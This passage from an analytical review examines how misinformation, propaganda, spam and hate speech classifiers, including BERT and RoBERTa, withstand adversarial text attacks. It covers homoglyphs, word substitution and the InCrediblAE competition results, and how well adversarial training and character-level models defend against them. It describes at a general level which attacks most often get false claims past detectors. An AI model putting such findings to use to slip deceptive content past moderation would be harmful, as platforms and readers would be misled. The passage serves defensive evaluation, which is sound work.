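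Glenski and colleagues recognise that a defence may "simply perform equally poorly" on all test sets. They therefore plot error rates on clean tweets and on a mixed set, which contains three versions of each test tweet: clean, with changed characters and with changed words. The character ensemble and the mixed ensemble have the lowest error rates, which is the strongest evidence for their conclusion. The undefended ELMo models have the largest relative differences of all, but they make fewer errors than the undefended BERT and GloVe models.

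The plot has no printed values, but the relative differences allow a partial check. If a model's error rate on clean tweets is *e*, and its relative differences for characters and words are Δ_C and Δ_W, its error rate on the mixed set is

*e* × (1 + (Δ_C + Δ_W) / 3)

For the undefended BERT model in the 3-way task, the multiplier is 1 + (0.36 + 0.37) / 3, or 1.24. For the character ensemble, it is 1 + (0.02 − 0.05) / 3, or 0.99. The ensemble therefore makes fewer errors on the mixed set as long as its error rate on clean tweets is no more than about 26% higher than the undefended model's. This margin is 25% with ELMo and 21% with GloVe.

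The same calculation for the 4-way task gives a margin of 22% with ELMo but none with BERT or GloVe. With BERT and GloVe, the character ensemble loses slightly more accuracy under attack than the undefended model, so it can outperform that model on the mixed set only if it makes about 2% fewer errors on clean tweets. Any advantage must therefore come from being a better classifier in general.

Also, two thirds of the tweets in the mixed set are altered. If the share in practice is much smaller, accuracy on clean text matters more and the margin shrinks. With 10% of tweets altered, half of them by each method, the undefended BERT model's multiplier in the 3-way task falls from 1.24 to about 1.04. The character ensemble would then lose its advantage if it made only 4% more errors on clean tweets.

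### Errors made with high confidence

A classifier's confidence matters when it determines which decisions people review. A platform might act automatically on decisions made with more than 90% confidence and send the rest to a moderator. Moderators would not see errors above this threshold, so Glenski and colleagues counted those errors separately.

In the 3-way task, most errors from models with fully word-perturbed training were confident errors. On word-perturbed tweets, the attack they had trained for, 85.7% of their errors had a confidence above 90%, so the moderator in this example would see about 14 of every 100 errors. The ELMo version was an exception, with confident errors on less than 0.5% of word-perturbed tweets. Confident errors were less common in the 4-way task, although BERT and ELMo models with half word-perturbed training made many of them on both clean and character-perturbed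 tweets.

The models' confidence peaks close to 100% on clean and character-perturbed tweets, but on word-perturbed tweets it peaks lower and is more spread out. A fall in confidence may therefore help a platform detect changed words, but it is little help in detecting changed characters.

The character and mixed ensembles made few confident errors, which the researchers count as a further advantage. This is partly because the researchers calculate an ensemble's confidence by averaging that of its members. If three members are 98%, 96% and 70% confident, the average is 88%, so the least confident member brings the verdict below the 90% threshold. This also happens to correct verdicts, and an ensemble that is rarely confident will send far more posts to moderators. A fair comparison would therefore also need the share of correct verdicts above 90%, which the study does not give.

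### Errors with serious consequences

Mistaking disinformation for propaganda is an error in the 3-way task, but readers know to be careful with news under either label. Mistaking disinformation for trustworthy news is worse. To count these high-impact errors, Glenski and colleagues reduced the three classes to two, trustworthy and deceptive. In the 4-way task, they separated satire from the other three classes because satire isn't meant to be believed.

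They then compared each model's F1 on the two classes with its F1 on all classes. F1 combines the share of a class's members that the model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. A high two-class score means the remaining confusion is mostly between similar classes.

Models with character-perturbed training made the fewest high-impact errors overall. Fully character-perturbed training performed well in both tasks and was better and steadier in the 4-way task, even though its errors there rose by about 30% under attack. These results are compatible if the model had a low error rate on clean tweets, because the 30% is a relative increase, and a rise from 40% to 52% would also be +30%. Its poor figure in the main table may therefore make this defence look worse than it is.

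Half-perturbed training on words did badly in the 3-way task, on both the full and two-class versions. Undefended models were the best single models on clean tweets but did much worse under attack.

These comparisons cover only the five single models, not the ensembles. The finding supports training on text with changed characters, but it is not direct evidence that an ensemble reduces the most harmful mistakes.

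The defences were better at separating satire from the rest than at separating trustworthy from deceptive news. The researchers suggest that propaganda and disinformation imitate factual reporting, whereas satire has a different purpose and probably a different style. This is plausible, but the difference may also arise partly because random guessing scores higher on the satire task. Guessing at random among three classes gives the right answer to "trustworthy or deceptive" 56% of the time, and guessing among four gives the right answer to "satire or not" 62.5% of the time. Whether this affects the comparison depends on how the researchers averaged F1 over the two classes, which they do not specify.

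### Many errors even with a defence

Across embeddings and attacks, the median error rate in the 3-way task, with all defences pooled, was between 56% and 59%. A typical model under attack was therefore right 41% to 44% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. A model with an error rate of 57% under attack and a relative difference of +2% would also mislabel about 56% of clean tweets. It would be robust in the sense that attacks barely changed its error rate, but too inaccurate for a platform to let it remove posts by itself.

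Some of these errors may have little to do with the attacks. When Volkova and colleagues compared five versions of their 2019 classifier on clean tweets, all five gave the same wrong label to about 31.5% of the tweets, and a vote among them can't correct these errors. The shared errors affected 40% of disinformation tweets and 37% of propaganda tweets, but fewer than 6% of tweets from verified news accounts. Annotators also confuse disinformation with propaganda, and one account can fit both classes, so some of the original labels may be doubtful, which a defence against altered text can't correct.

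Glenski and colleagues also conclude that character attacks are more effective than word attacks. In the 3-way task, the two attacks had similar median error rates, and only the worst cases were clearly worse under the character attack. In the 4-way task, the character attack had the higher median and mean. But the undefended models hardly show this pattern. In the 3-way task, their errors rose slightly more under the word attack, even though the character attack damages about three times as many words. The advantage of character attacks therefore comes mainly from the defended models, and partly from the ensembles and single models in the 4-way task.

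### Images may account for part of the robustness

Neither attack changes the image. If the text becomes unreadable, the classifier can still use the image, and a model that has learned to rely on images will look robust against any change to the text. Glenski and colleagues do not report a test with the text removed, so the following is an inference from other results.

In their 2019 paper, Volkova and colleagues tested an image-only classifier. Its F1 was 0.462 in the 3-way task, compared with 0.596 for a text-only classifier. In the 4-way task, both scored 0.507. They noticed that hoax tweets often had pictures of newspapers or magazine articles, that graphs and charts were typical of conspiracy tweets, and that disinformation images often had white text printed over them. Homoglyphs in a tweet's text don't affect these image features.

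With classes of nearly equal size, an F1 of 0.462 corresponds very roughly to an error rate of 54%. The median model under attack in 2021, which had the text, the word counts and the image, got 56% to 59% wrong. F1 is not the same as accuracy and the two data sets differ slightly, but a typical attacked model seems to have done no better than it could have with the image alone.

The result for the undefended GloVe model in the 4-way task supports the same conclusion. GloVe has no entry for most words that contain a homoglyph, so the character attack left the model with few words it could use. Yet it made no more errors on the altered tweets than on the clean ones. Either the model hardly used the text, or the attack happened to correct as many errors as it caused.

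Reliance on the image could also explain the most puzzling result in the main table. In the 3-way task, the character ensemble made no more errors on word-perturbed tweets than on clean ones, although none of its members had trained on changed words. The word ensemble, which had two members trained on changed words, made 11% to 21% more errors on the perturbed tweets. Training on tweets in which most words are damaged would push a model to rely on the image instead, making it less sensitive to any change in the text.

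Other results limit this explanation. Undefended models in the 3-way task made a third more errors when the text changed, so the text influenced them. In the 4-way task, models with character-perturbed training did much better on clean tweets than on altered ones, which would be impossible if they used only the image. It is also unclear whether the researchers counted the biased and subjective words before altering the tweets. If they did, the classifier still received a summary of the original wording during the attack.

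More recent work suggests that heavy reliance on images is common. *What Improves Multimodal Misinformation Detection?* (Sharma and Patil, 2026) compared 675 combinations of model components and data on three collections of texts with images. Removing the image lowered accuracy by an average of 16.9 percentage points, while removing the text lowered it by 5.8. The gap varied greatly between collections. On MiRAGeNews, a collection of AI-generated news, the losses were 26.6 and 8.5 points, and on the most balanced collection they were 10.0 and 5.3.

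This kind of robustness would also be easy to defeat. *Unveiling Modality Bias* (2025) warns that if one type of input reveals the label in the training data, the trained detector may be vulnerable to attacks on that input. Against an image-dependent classifier, a propagandist can keep the text and choose another picture. And if the 2021 models are robust because of the picture, the same defences may do less for text-only classifiers, such as those in BODEGA.

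### What the two tasks show about task dependence

With all three embeddings, character-perturbed training kept errors within 2% of their clean level in the 3-way task, but errors rose by at least 30% in the 4-way task. Such a large and consistent difference between the tasks is unlikely to be an accident of one model. The study is good evidence that developers can't assume a defence tested on one deception task will work on another.

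The comparison is much weaker evidence about why the results differ between the two tasks. The 3-way task separates trustworthy from strongly deceptive sources, while the 4-way task separates milder kinds of deception from one another. But the 3-way task also has 22 times as many tweets. Glenski and colleagues report a single set of training settings, including ten passes through the data and a learning rate of one in a million, which makes each adjustment to the model very small. If they processed the same number of tweets per adjustment in both tasks, the 3-way models received about 22 times as many adjustments, and the 4-way models may not have had enough training to learn what altered text looks like. Training the 3-way models on a random 2,500 tweets would have tested this, but the study did not do so.

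The small data set also makes the 4-way figures uncertain. The 2019 study kept 10% of its tweets for testing. If the 2021 study did the same, the 4-way test set had about 250 tweets. With half of them wrong on clean text, the character ensemble's +2% with GloVe would mean two or three more errors, and its +15% with ELMo about 19. The 95% margin of error for a 50% error rate on 250 tweets is about 6 percentage points, or 12% of the rate itself. Using the same tweets in both test sets should reduce the uncertainty of the difference somewhat, but defences only a few points apart could still easily change rank with another sample. The researchers report no significance tests. The 3-way figures would rest on about 5,450 test tweets and are much more precise.

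In some cases, the choice of embedding mattered almost as much as the task. In the 4-way task, the undefended models' errors under the character attack rose by 0% with GloVe and 52% with ELMo, a wider gap than that between the two tasks for any defence in the table. The results therefore support using a character ensemble on 4-way data with ELMo, but its value with GloVe is doubtful because the undefended models were just as steady.

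## Training classifiers on attacked text

Glenski and colleagues altered their training tweets at random and did not check whether the alterations misled the classifier. A more demanding kind of adversarial training uses an attack program to search for versions of a text that the classifier gets wrong. The classifier then trains on those versions with their correct labels.

### Preparing for the worst version of each text

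Training adjusts a classifier's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. The usual loss for one text is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier gives the correct class. When BERT-ATTACK changed "Despite" to "Given" in the propaganda sentence, *p* fell from 0.95 to 0.45, and the loss rose from 0.05 to 0.79.

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on texts as their authors wrote them. Adversarial training minimises the average loss on the worst permitted version of each text:

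min over *θ* of E[ max over *x\** in *S*(*x*) of *L*(*f_θ*(*x\**), *y*) ]

Here *θ* stands for the classifier's weights, *S*(*x*) for the set of permitted versions of the text *x*, *y* for the correct label, *L* for the loss and E for the average over all training texts. The attacker solves the inner "max" and the developer solves the outer "min". The two steps alternate because changing the weights may change which version of the text has the highest loss. Aleksander Madry and colleagues popularised this objective in 2018 with work on images.

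A program can quickly find a near-worst version of an image by changing every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. Text can't be changed in such small steps, so the program has to try combinations of replacements. If each word in a ten-word sentence has five acceptable substitutes, the sentence has 6^10 versions, or about 60 million.

Attack programs try only a tiny share of these, but even that takes many queries. Against an ordinary BERT classifier, BERT-ATTACK needs about 80 queries per propaganda sentence and about 650 per hyperpartisan article. At that rate, attacking every training text in BODEGA once would take about 1 million queries for propaganda and 39 million for hyperpartisan news. The full objective requires repeating these attacks many times as the weights change.

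To save computation, some developers add noise to the embeddings, which can be changed in small steps. This has worked poorly against attacks that change words. In *Iron Sharpens Iron*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two such methods on a detector of machine-written text. Their attacks had an average success rate of 45% with no defence, 43% with one method and 48% with the other.

Another solution is to keep *S*(*x*) very small. In *MANTIS* (2026), a language model prepares six rewrites of each news article in advance, and the classifier trains on the original and whichever rewrite currently has the highest loss. On celebrity news, rewriting the test articles reversed 5.1% of the classifier's correct predictions, compared with 9.0% when it trained on a randomly chosen rewrite. On political news, the figures were 7.5% and 9.8%, a difference of about two articles in a test set of 90.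 Training on the highest-loss rewrite therefore seems to help, at least when there are only six rewrites.

### Generating the attacked texts once

Most developers of text classifiers use a cheaper method, which Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Better Robustness by More Coverage*, call adversarial data augmentation:

1. Train a classifier on clean text.
2. Run an attack program on the training texts and keep the altered versions that overturn a correct verdict.
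3. Give each altered version its original label and add it to the clean texts.
4. Train on the combined set.

The stored texts misled the classifier when it had its old weights. Step 4 changes those weights, and nobody has searched for the versions that mislead the updated classifier.

Training on attacked text can teach a classifier not to depend on one fragile cue. If the same article appears once with "miracle cure" and once with "remarkable cure", labelled unreliable both times, the classifier has to use other evidence. This should also help when a typo causes "miracle" to be split into fragments.

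A classifier trained on attacked text can learn to recognise the attack program's word choices. Cristescu and Spînu (2026), in *A Comprehensive Approach to Fake News Detection with Adversarial Training and Model Explainability*, counted the replacements that three attack programs made in news articles. The programs replaced "said" more than 700 times, mostly with words such as "aforesaid" or "stated". They also replaced "support" with "patronise" and "president" with "chairwoman". Few journalists write "aforesaid", so a classifier could learn to treat the word as a sign of an attack.

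Because step 2 keeps only successful attacks, the old classifier was wrong about every stored text and right about every corresponding original. With two classes, a new classifier could get them all right just by following the old rules and reversing the verdict whenever it detects the attacker's vocabulary. It would still depend on "miracle" as much as before. An attacker with another source of synonyms would leave none of the familiar signs, and an attacker who can query the new classifier would drop the replacements that no longer work.

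No published test on misinformation separately measures the different things a classifier learns from attacked text. The best available evidence comes from attacking the trained classifier again, preferably with attack programs that were not used to train it.

### What happened in InCrediblAE

The InCrediblAE competition included a classifier trained on attacked text in all five tasks. The six teams attacked three classifiers per task: the BiLSTM, an ordinary BERT, and a "surprise" RoBERTa model with adversarial training, which the organisers revealed a week before the deadline. Przybyła and colleagues had trained the RoBERTa model for one pass through the clean data, attacked the training texts with BERT-ATTACK, and trained it for another pass on the clean texts plus the successful attacks. For hyperpartisan news, they could attack only 6,000 articles, a tenth of the training data.

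The teams used a wide range of methods:

- OpenFact chained several word-replacement programs, including a more thorough version of BERT-ATTACK, and called the next one whenever one failed.
- TextTrojaners used a language model to replace or delete words, and kept several partly altered versions of the text in play at once.
- Palöri masked words to find the vulnerable ones, then replaced them with a language model's suggestions.
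- MMU_NLP combined word replacement with look-alike characters.
- TurQUaz evolved combinations of character changes, of which only homoglyphs and split words proved effective.
- SINAI used only look-alike characters.

The organisers also ran BERT-ATTACK itself and DeepWordBug, an older program that changes letters. The table shows each attack's success rate in percent, first against ordinary BERT and then against the trained RoBERTa.

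| Attack | Changes | Propaganda | Hyperpartisan news | COVID-19 tweets | Rumours | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | Words | 70 → 32 | 96 → 67 | 74 → 68 | 44 → 41 | 77 → 79 |
| OpenFact | Words | 97 → 93 | 100 → 99 | 91 → 99 | 78 → 71 | 100 → 100 |
| TextTrojaners | Words | 99 → 97 | 100 → 100 | 98 → 100 | 80 → 87 | 100 → 100 |
| Palöri | Words | 97 → 54 | 96 → 57 | 96 → 99 | 45 → 47 | 98 → 100 |
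| MMU_NLP | Both | 47 → 40 | 86 → 77 | 82 → 76 | 37 → 35 | 73 → 68 |
| TurQUaz | Characters | 68 → 26 | 84 → 47 | 96 → 75 | 38 → 28 | 100 → 100 |
| SINAI | Characters | 43 → 31 | 27 → 41 | 47 → 18 | 14 → 10 | 97 → 50 |
| DeepWordBug | Characters | 36 → 17 | 29 → 21 | 39 → 28 | 23 → 18 | 53 → 46 |

Most tasks have about 400 texts, so a difference of less than 6 or 7 points could be due to chance. BERT-ATTACK, the program used in training, clearly became less effective on propaganda and hyperpartisan news. It was about as effective as before on rumours and fact-checking, and its 6-point drop on COVID-19 tweets is borderline.

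Training on attacked text barely reduced the success of the two strongest teams. On hyperpartisan news, OpenFact changed 99% of the trained classifier's verdicts, while BERT-ATTACK changed 67%. Since OpenFact's toolkit included a variant of BERT-ATTACK, the classifier seems to have become resistant to BERT-ATTACK's limited search more than to word replacement in general.

Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) later extended the TextTrojaners method in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*. They report a success rate of over 99% on the BODEGA tasks, with the trained RoBERTa among their targets.

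### Did the training cause the improvement?

The two classifiers in the table differ in more than their training texts. BERT and RoBERTa were pretrained differently and use different tokenizers. Unlike RoBERTa, this version of BERT ignores capital letters. BERT was also trained for five epochs and RoBERTa for two. A fair comparison would need a RoBERTa trained in the same way without the attacked texts, but InCrediblAE did not include one.

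The results for character attacks suggest that the other differences matter. The training included no character attacks, yet their average success rates over the five tasks fell from 46% to 30% for SINAI, from 77% to 55% for TurQUaz and from 36% to 26% for DeepWordBug. BERT-ATTACK's average fell proportionally less, from 72% to 57%. Training on word replacements may have taught the classifier to rely less on any single word, which would help against both kinds of attack. But the tokenizers could also produce this pattern, because RoBERTa's can break any unfamiliar character into bytes, while BERT's may turn the whole word into "unknown".

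BERT-ATTACK changed an average of 85% of the BiLSTM's verdicts and 72% of ordinary BERT's. Neither model had trained on attacked text, so the choice of model alone can affect the results almost as much as the difference between BERT and the adversarially trained RoBERTa. InCrediblAE is therefore good evidence that a classifier with adversarial training can still be easy to fool, but it does not reliably show how much the training helped.

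### More queries and more damage to the text

The trained classifier did increase the number of queries attackers needed. TextTrojaners needed an average of 4,097 queries per propaganda sentence against BERT and 10,287 against the trained RoBERTa. At 100 posts a day, attacking one sentence would take about 103 days instead of 41. On rumours, the average rose from 10,619 queries to 15,458. OpenFact did not report its query counts.

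Query counts also rose for attacks that had needed fewer queries. BERT-ATTACK's average rose from 648 to 1,782 on hyperpartisan articles, and Palöri's from 65 to 482 on propaganda sentences. There were exceptions, such as TextTrojaners on fact-checking, where the average fell from 1,391 to 499.

Attackers also had to change more of the text. When TextTrojaners attacked propaganda sentences, the automatic score for preserved meaning fell from 0.71 against BERT to 0.55 against the trained RoBERTa. The BODEGA score fell from 0.62 to 0.45, although the success rate barely changed.

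This helps in practice if a platform limits how often users can try again. Przybyła and colleagues recommend restricting access to the classifier as a first barrier. But the limit would have to be strict for short texts. BERT-ATTACK needed only 118 queries per propaganda sentence against the trained classifier, little more than a day's posts, and it changed about a third of the classifier's decisions.

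### Which successful attacks keep the meaning

The human check of fact-checking attacks covered successful attacks on the trained RoBERTa. One participant and one organiser judged each pair of texts, and another organiser settled disagreements. Initial agreement between the first two was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Multiplying each team's success rate by the share of those successes that kept the original meaning gives a rough estimate of how often its attacks fooled the classifier without changing the meaning.

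| Team | Verdicts changed | Meaning kept, among successes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMU_NLP | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| TurQUaz | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| SINAI | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| Palöri | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| OpenFact | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | 100% | 7% | 7% |

The three teams that only replaced words had perfect success rates, but they usually changed what the claim said. OpenFact, for example, altered times and places. TextTrojaners chose words that fitted the context without comparing them to the words they replaced. By this estimate, altered characters are a far greater threat to a fact-checking system than replaced words, because they get the original falsehood past the classifier in at least half of cases.

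The same problem may explain why adversarial training gave no protection against BERT-ATTACK in fact-checking. When the program makes a true claim false, as with the altered film date, the text keeps the label "credible" in the training set. The classifier then learns to ignore a discrepancy it should detect. The organisers did not have people check the training texts, so the number of wrong labels is unknown, but a word-replacement program could easily produce many.

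In propaganda or hyperpartisan news, a changed name or date seldom affects the label, so word replacement is a more serious threat there. The organisers also point out that readers may distrust and ignore a post whose homoglyphs look odd, an effect the judges did not measure.

### Stored attacks and fresh attacks

The teams in InCrediblAE attacked the trained classifier. A common alternative is to attack the old classifier, store the altered texts, and count how many the new classifier gets right, but this can make a defence look far better than it is.

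Si and colleagues demonstrated the problem without a defence. They trained BERT to tell positive from negative film reviews and attacked it with TextFooler, which reduced its accuracy to 3%. Then they trained BERT again on the same clean data with a different random seed, the number that determines the output layer's starting values and the order of the training texts. This second model correctly classified 77% of the altered reviews saved from the first attack, but its accuracy was 2% when they ran TextFooler against it directly.

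The second classifier was no more robust than the first. It probably seemed better because attack programs stop as soon as the verdict changes, which leaves the text just past the first classifier's threshold, as with the propaganda sentence that ended at 54.65% "no propaganda". A classifier that scores texts slightly differently will classify many of them correctly, until an attacker makes one or two more changes.

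The effect also occurs outside text. In *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020), an image classifier retrained on attacked images classified 90.8% of stored attacks correctly, but 99% of fresh attacks on it succeeded. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) tested logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. At the strongest attack setting, 46.8% of fresh attacks succeeded after training on a stored set, compared with 2.4% after training with attacks regenerated at each training step. That experiment relied on small numerical steps, so the gap for text could be quite different.

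Cristescu and Spînu tested their retrained classifier only on stored attacks. They had fine-tuned RoBERTa on about 85,000 real and fake news articles, where its F1 for fake news was 99.5%. They then attacked 800 test articles with each of three programs. TextFooler and PWWS, which replace words with synonyms, succeeded on 686 and 644 articles respectively. TextBugger, which also changes spellings, succeeded on 540. On average, the programs replaced 34 words per article.

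Cristescu and Spînu built a new training set of 11,000 texts from successful attacks on other articles and the originals of those articles. After further training, the model's F1 was 99% on both the original data and the set containing attacked articles. Half of that set is unaltered originals, but with a score this high, the model must also have classified nearly all the attacked articles correctly.

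All those texts had been written to fool the earlier version of the model. The paper reports no new attack on the retrained version and leaves adaptive attacks to future work. It also has no control model retrained without attacked texts. In the film-review experiment, a model with no defence reached 77% on stored attacks, so part of the 99% may not be due to adversarial training.

The figure is still useful for some kinds of attack. A propaganda network might repost one altered article for months, or build its attacks on an old copy of the classifier, and retraining should stop many of those posts. But the figure gives a platform little information about a user who keeps editing a post until it gets through.

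### How much one-off training helps under fresh attack

Si and colleagues also trained classifiers on data that included stored attacks, then ran new attacks on those classifiers. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy under attack on two collections of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2, and on AG News, where the task is to identify a news item's topic.

| Data and attack | No defence | With attacked texts | With attacked texts and mixing |
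|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, PWWS | 28% | 25% | 55% |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 6% | 13% | 52% |
| SST-2, PWWS | 28% | 25% | 42% |
| SST-2, TextFooler | 5% | 10% | 17% |
| AG News, PWWS | 48% | 67% | 70% |
| AG News, TextFooler | 26% | 45% | 56% |

On film reviews, adding the attacked texts to the training data raised accuracy by a few points or lowered it slightly. Si and colleagues conclude that the usual method is ineffective against new attacks, but in their own AG News tests it raised accuracy by 19 points under both programs. Topic classification may be easier to protect because a news item contains many words about its topic, whereas the verdict on a review can depend on one or two words.

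The "mixing" in the last column is meant to make up for having too few attacked texts. During training, the program blends the internal representations of two texts, for example 70% of one and 30% of the other, and blends their labels in the same proportion. The resulting training examples don't correspond to any written text, but they fill some of the space between the stored attacks. The column gives the better of two variants for each row. The gains are large on IMDB, but even there attackers fooled the model on nearly half of the reviews. The method is not routinely tested on misinformation data, and its value there remains unknown.

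Other attacks on detectors leave the article unchanged. In *CogniDir* (2025), the attacker posts misleading comments under a news item, because the detector also takes comments as input. Adding such comments to the training data reduced the attack's average success rate by 45%, to 11.6%.

### Does training against one attack help against another?

Research on detecting spam and machine-written text has tested more combinations of attacks than research on detecting misinformation. The tasks differ, but the classifiers are similar.

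Li and colleagues compared detectors of machine-written text. Training on small edits cut the success rate of such edits from 35% to 5%, but the rate for paraphrasing fell only from 71% to 55%, and for TextFooler from 72% to 71%. Training on paraphrases instead cut the success rate of paraphrasing to 6%, but edits still succeeded 32% of the time. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models that rate texts, where training against either swapped words or inserted passages did not reliably protect against the other.

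Training on some kinds of character change can help a classifier handle others. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained BERT on spam messages with inserted letters and invisible characters, then tested it on other alterations. It caught 96.4% of messages with extra spaces and 79.7% of those with homoglyphs, while a model trained on every attack caught 98.7% and 99.5% respectively. The researchers conclude that robustness transfers within a family of similar attacks but not to homoglyphs.

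The results before adversarial training make that contrast less sharp. The original BERT caught 94.1% of messages with extra spaces and 41.3% of those with homoglyphs. The limited training achieved half of the possible improvement for extra spaces and two thirds for homoglyphs. The training therefore did transfer to homoglyphs, although they remained the larger weakness.

Some of this transfer may come from a shortcut. Salman and colleagues added altered spam to the training data but no altered legitimate messages, and they tested the alterations only on spam, so a model could do very well by treating any strange spelling as a sign of spam. In misinformation detection, the same shortcut would penalise people who make typos. Developers can guard against this by altering texts from both classes, as Glenski and colleagues did, and by measuring false alarms on altered credible posts.

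Training on every known type of attack doesn't guarantee detection either. Sai Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Attack*, trained a detector of machine-written news on character, word and sentence changes together. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, it caught 59% of machine-written texts with mixed character changes, 53% with mixed word changes and 49% with mixed sentence changes. It caught 44% of those altered only with homoglyphs and 51% of those paraphrased, even though both attacks were in the training data.

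These percentages are imprecise because the test set contained only about 109 human texts, so a single text could determine the 1% threshold. Sai Teja and colleagues also do not report how the same detector performs under attack without adversarial training, so the benefit of that training is unclear.

Li and colleagues got the broadest protection by training an attacker and a detector together, which is closer to the original min-max objective. At each step, the attacker learns which words matter most and replaces them, and the detector trains on the result. TextFooler's success rate fell from 72% to 6%, and paraphrasing's from 71% to 3%, although the detector had trained on neither. A competing method with a fixed training set cut TextFooler's rate to 11%, so broad transfer does not require regenerating the attacks. The jointly trained detector was weakest against the attacker it had trained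 with, which still succeeded 46% of the time, down from 97%, and needed an average of 191 queries instead of 63.

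## Models that read characters, and repairing text before classification

Adversarial training exposes the classifier to damaged words. Two other defences are meant to reduce the damage. A developer can use a classifier that reads single characters or bytes, so that a typo alters only a small part of its input, or run a program that restores the usual spelling before the classifier reads the text. Both defences are designed for changed characters and do little against changed words.

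### From characters to a class

The simplest character-reading classifier counts character n-grams, which are runs of *n* neighbouring characters. The invented headline "doctor reveals secret miracle cure" has 34 characters, including spaces, so it contains 32 runs of three: "doc", "oct", "cto" and so on. The classifier learns a weight for each run in training, then scores a new text by adding up the weights of its runs. Typing "doctro" for "doctor" changes four runs and leaves 28 intact, including "doc" and "oct".

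A character convolutional network learns its own character patterns. It gives each character an embedding and slides small filters along the text, each covering a window of a few characters. A filter produces a high number where the characters resemble the pattern it has learned, such as "mirac", and the network usually keeps only the highest number from each filter. A typo affects only the windows that contain it, and a near match can still produce a fairly high number. ELMo, one of the three embeddings in the 2021 study, builds its word vectors this way.

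A byte-level transformer gives each byte an embedding, then combines information from all positions in the text by comparing them in pairs. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. In the training data used in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (Bao, Leng and colleagues, 2026), one word piece corresponds to about 4.3 bytes, so reading bytes instead of word pieces would take about 18 times as many comparisons.

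Newer designs avoid most of this cost by grouping bytes into chunks. In H-Net, the design that Bao and colleagues adapted, a small encoder turns each byte into a vector, and a router compares the vectors of neighbouring bytes:

*p* = ½ × (1 − cos(*x*_current, *x*_next))

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The router ends the chunk when *p* is at least 0.5, which happens when the cosine is zero or less. A large transformer then processes the chunks. The router nearly always ends a chunk just before a space, so "doctro" would probably stay in one chunk, and its vector would be computed from the same six letters as the vector for "doctor".

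### Typos and spaces in hate speech

The best-known early evidence for character-reading models comes from hate speech detection. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) attacked two classifiers that count runs of one to five characters and five classifiers that read whole words. The table compares one of the character models with an LSTM, the word model that scored highest under typos and leetspeak (numbers in place of letters). The figures are F1 scores for the hate class, first under attack and then after adversarial training on the same kind of change.

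| Change to the text | Character model | Word model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Two inner letters swapped in each longer word | 0.60 → 0.71 | 0.40 → 0.66 |
| Leetspeak | 0.61 → 0.74 | 0.19 → 0.71 |
| A space added inside words | 0.75 → 0.71 | 0.42 → 0.64 |
| All spaces removed | 0.54 → 0.75 | 0.00 → 0.02 |
| 10 to 50 common words added at the end | 0.48 → 0.68 | 0.27 → 0.68 |

Adding spaces did not affect the character model, but removing every space lowered its score by more than a quarter. Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that runs of characters at the edges of words are especially informative. For example, a run that begins with a space can distinguish the word "hate" from the same four letters inside "whatever". Stripping the spaces from both the training and test texts solved the problem, and the model then had an F1 of 0.74 however the attacker changed the spacing. This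 fix does not work for the word model, because a comment without spaces becomes one long unknown word.

Some of the character models' advantage may come from the data, because Gröndahl and colleagues attacked them only on Wikipedia comments, which averaged 84 words, and attacked the word models only on tweets, which averaged 20. Adversarial training also closed most of the gap, except when the attacker removed the spaces. The word models replaced every unfamiliar word with "unknown", a weakness that word pieces have since reduced.

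### After both kinds of model have trained on noise

In a more recent comparison, Bao and colleagues converted Llama 3.2, a word-piece language model with three billion parameters, into byte-level models. They used distillation, which trains a new model to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. One version reads bytes but still writes word pieces, while another reads and writes bytes.

They tested all three models on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model picks the most plausible of four endings to a short description, so random guessing gives 25% accuracy. They then trained each model for ten passes on noisy HellaSwag questions and tested it again. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after this training.

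| Test text | Word pieces | Reads bytes, writes word pieces | Reads and writes bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 73.8 → 71.9 | 72.9 → 73.6 | 71.4 → 70.9 |
| Spaces between letters | 46.6 → 46.6 | 48.8 → 56.1 | 32.3 → 55.6 |
| Missing letters | 52.0 → 59.3 | 52.3 → 58.3 | 49.2 → 51.7 |
| Random capitals | 53.8 → 57.6 | 51.8 → 56.4 | 48.1 → 60.7 |
| Repeated letters | 49.1 → 58.6 | 48.7 → 56.4 | 44.4 → 50.6 |
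| All capitals | 69.1 → 64.1 | 64.8 → 67.7 | 63.4 → 64.7 |
| Average of the five kinds of noise | 54.1 → 57.2 | 53.3 → 59.0 | 47.5 → 56.7 |

Reading bytes gave no overall advantage before the models were trained on noise. After that training, the model that reads bytes and writes word pieces was 1.7 points ahead of the word-piece model on noisy text, while the fully byte-level model finished slightly behind the word-piece model. The model that reads bytes and writes word pieces is the better guide for a deception classifier, which has to read text but not write it.

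The 1.7 points come entirely from text with spaces between the letters. Without that row, the averages after training are 59.9% for word pieces, 59.7% for the model that reads bytes and writes word pieces, and 56.9% for the fully byte-level model. So once both kinds of model have been trained on the same noise, little of the advantage remains except on spaced-out text, where word pieces are weak. A short repair rule that joins single letters could remove much of that weakness, provided the gaps between words stay wider than those between letters.

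Bao and colleagues prefer a robustness score, which divides a model's accuracy above guessing on noisy text by its accuracy above guessing on clean text. After training, the score is 69.0 for the fully byte-level model and 68.7 for the word-piece model, although the byte-level model is less accurate on both clean and noisy text. Like the relative differences in the 2021 study, the score can make a weak model look robust.

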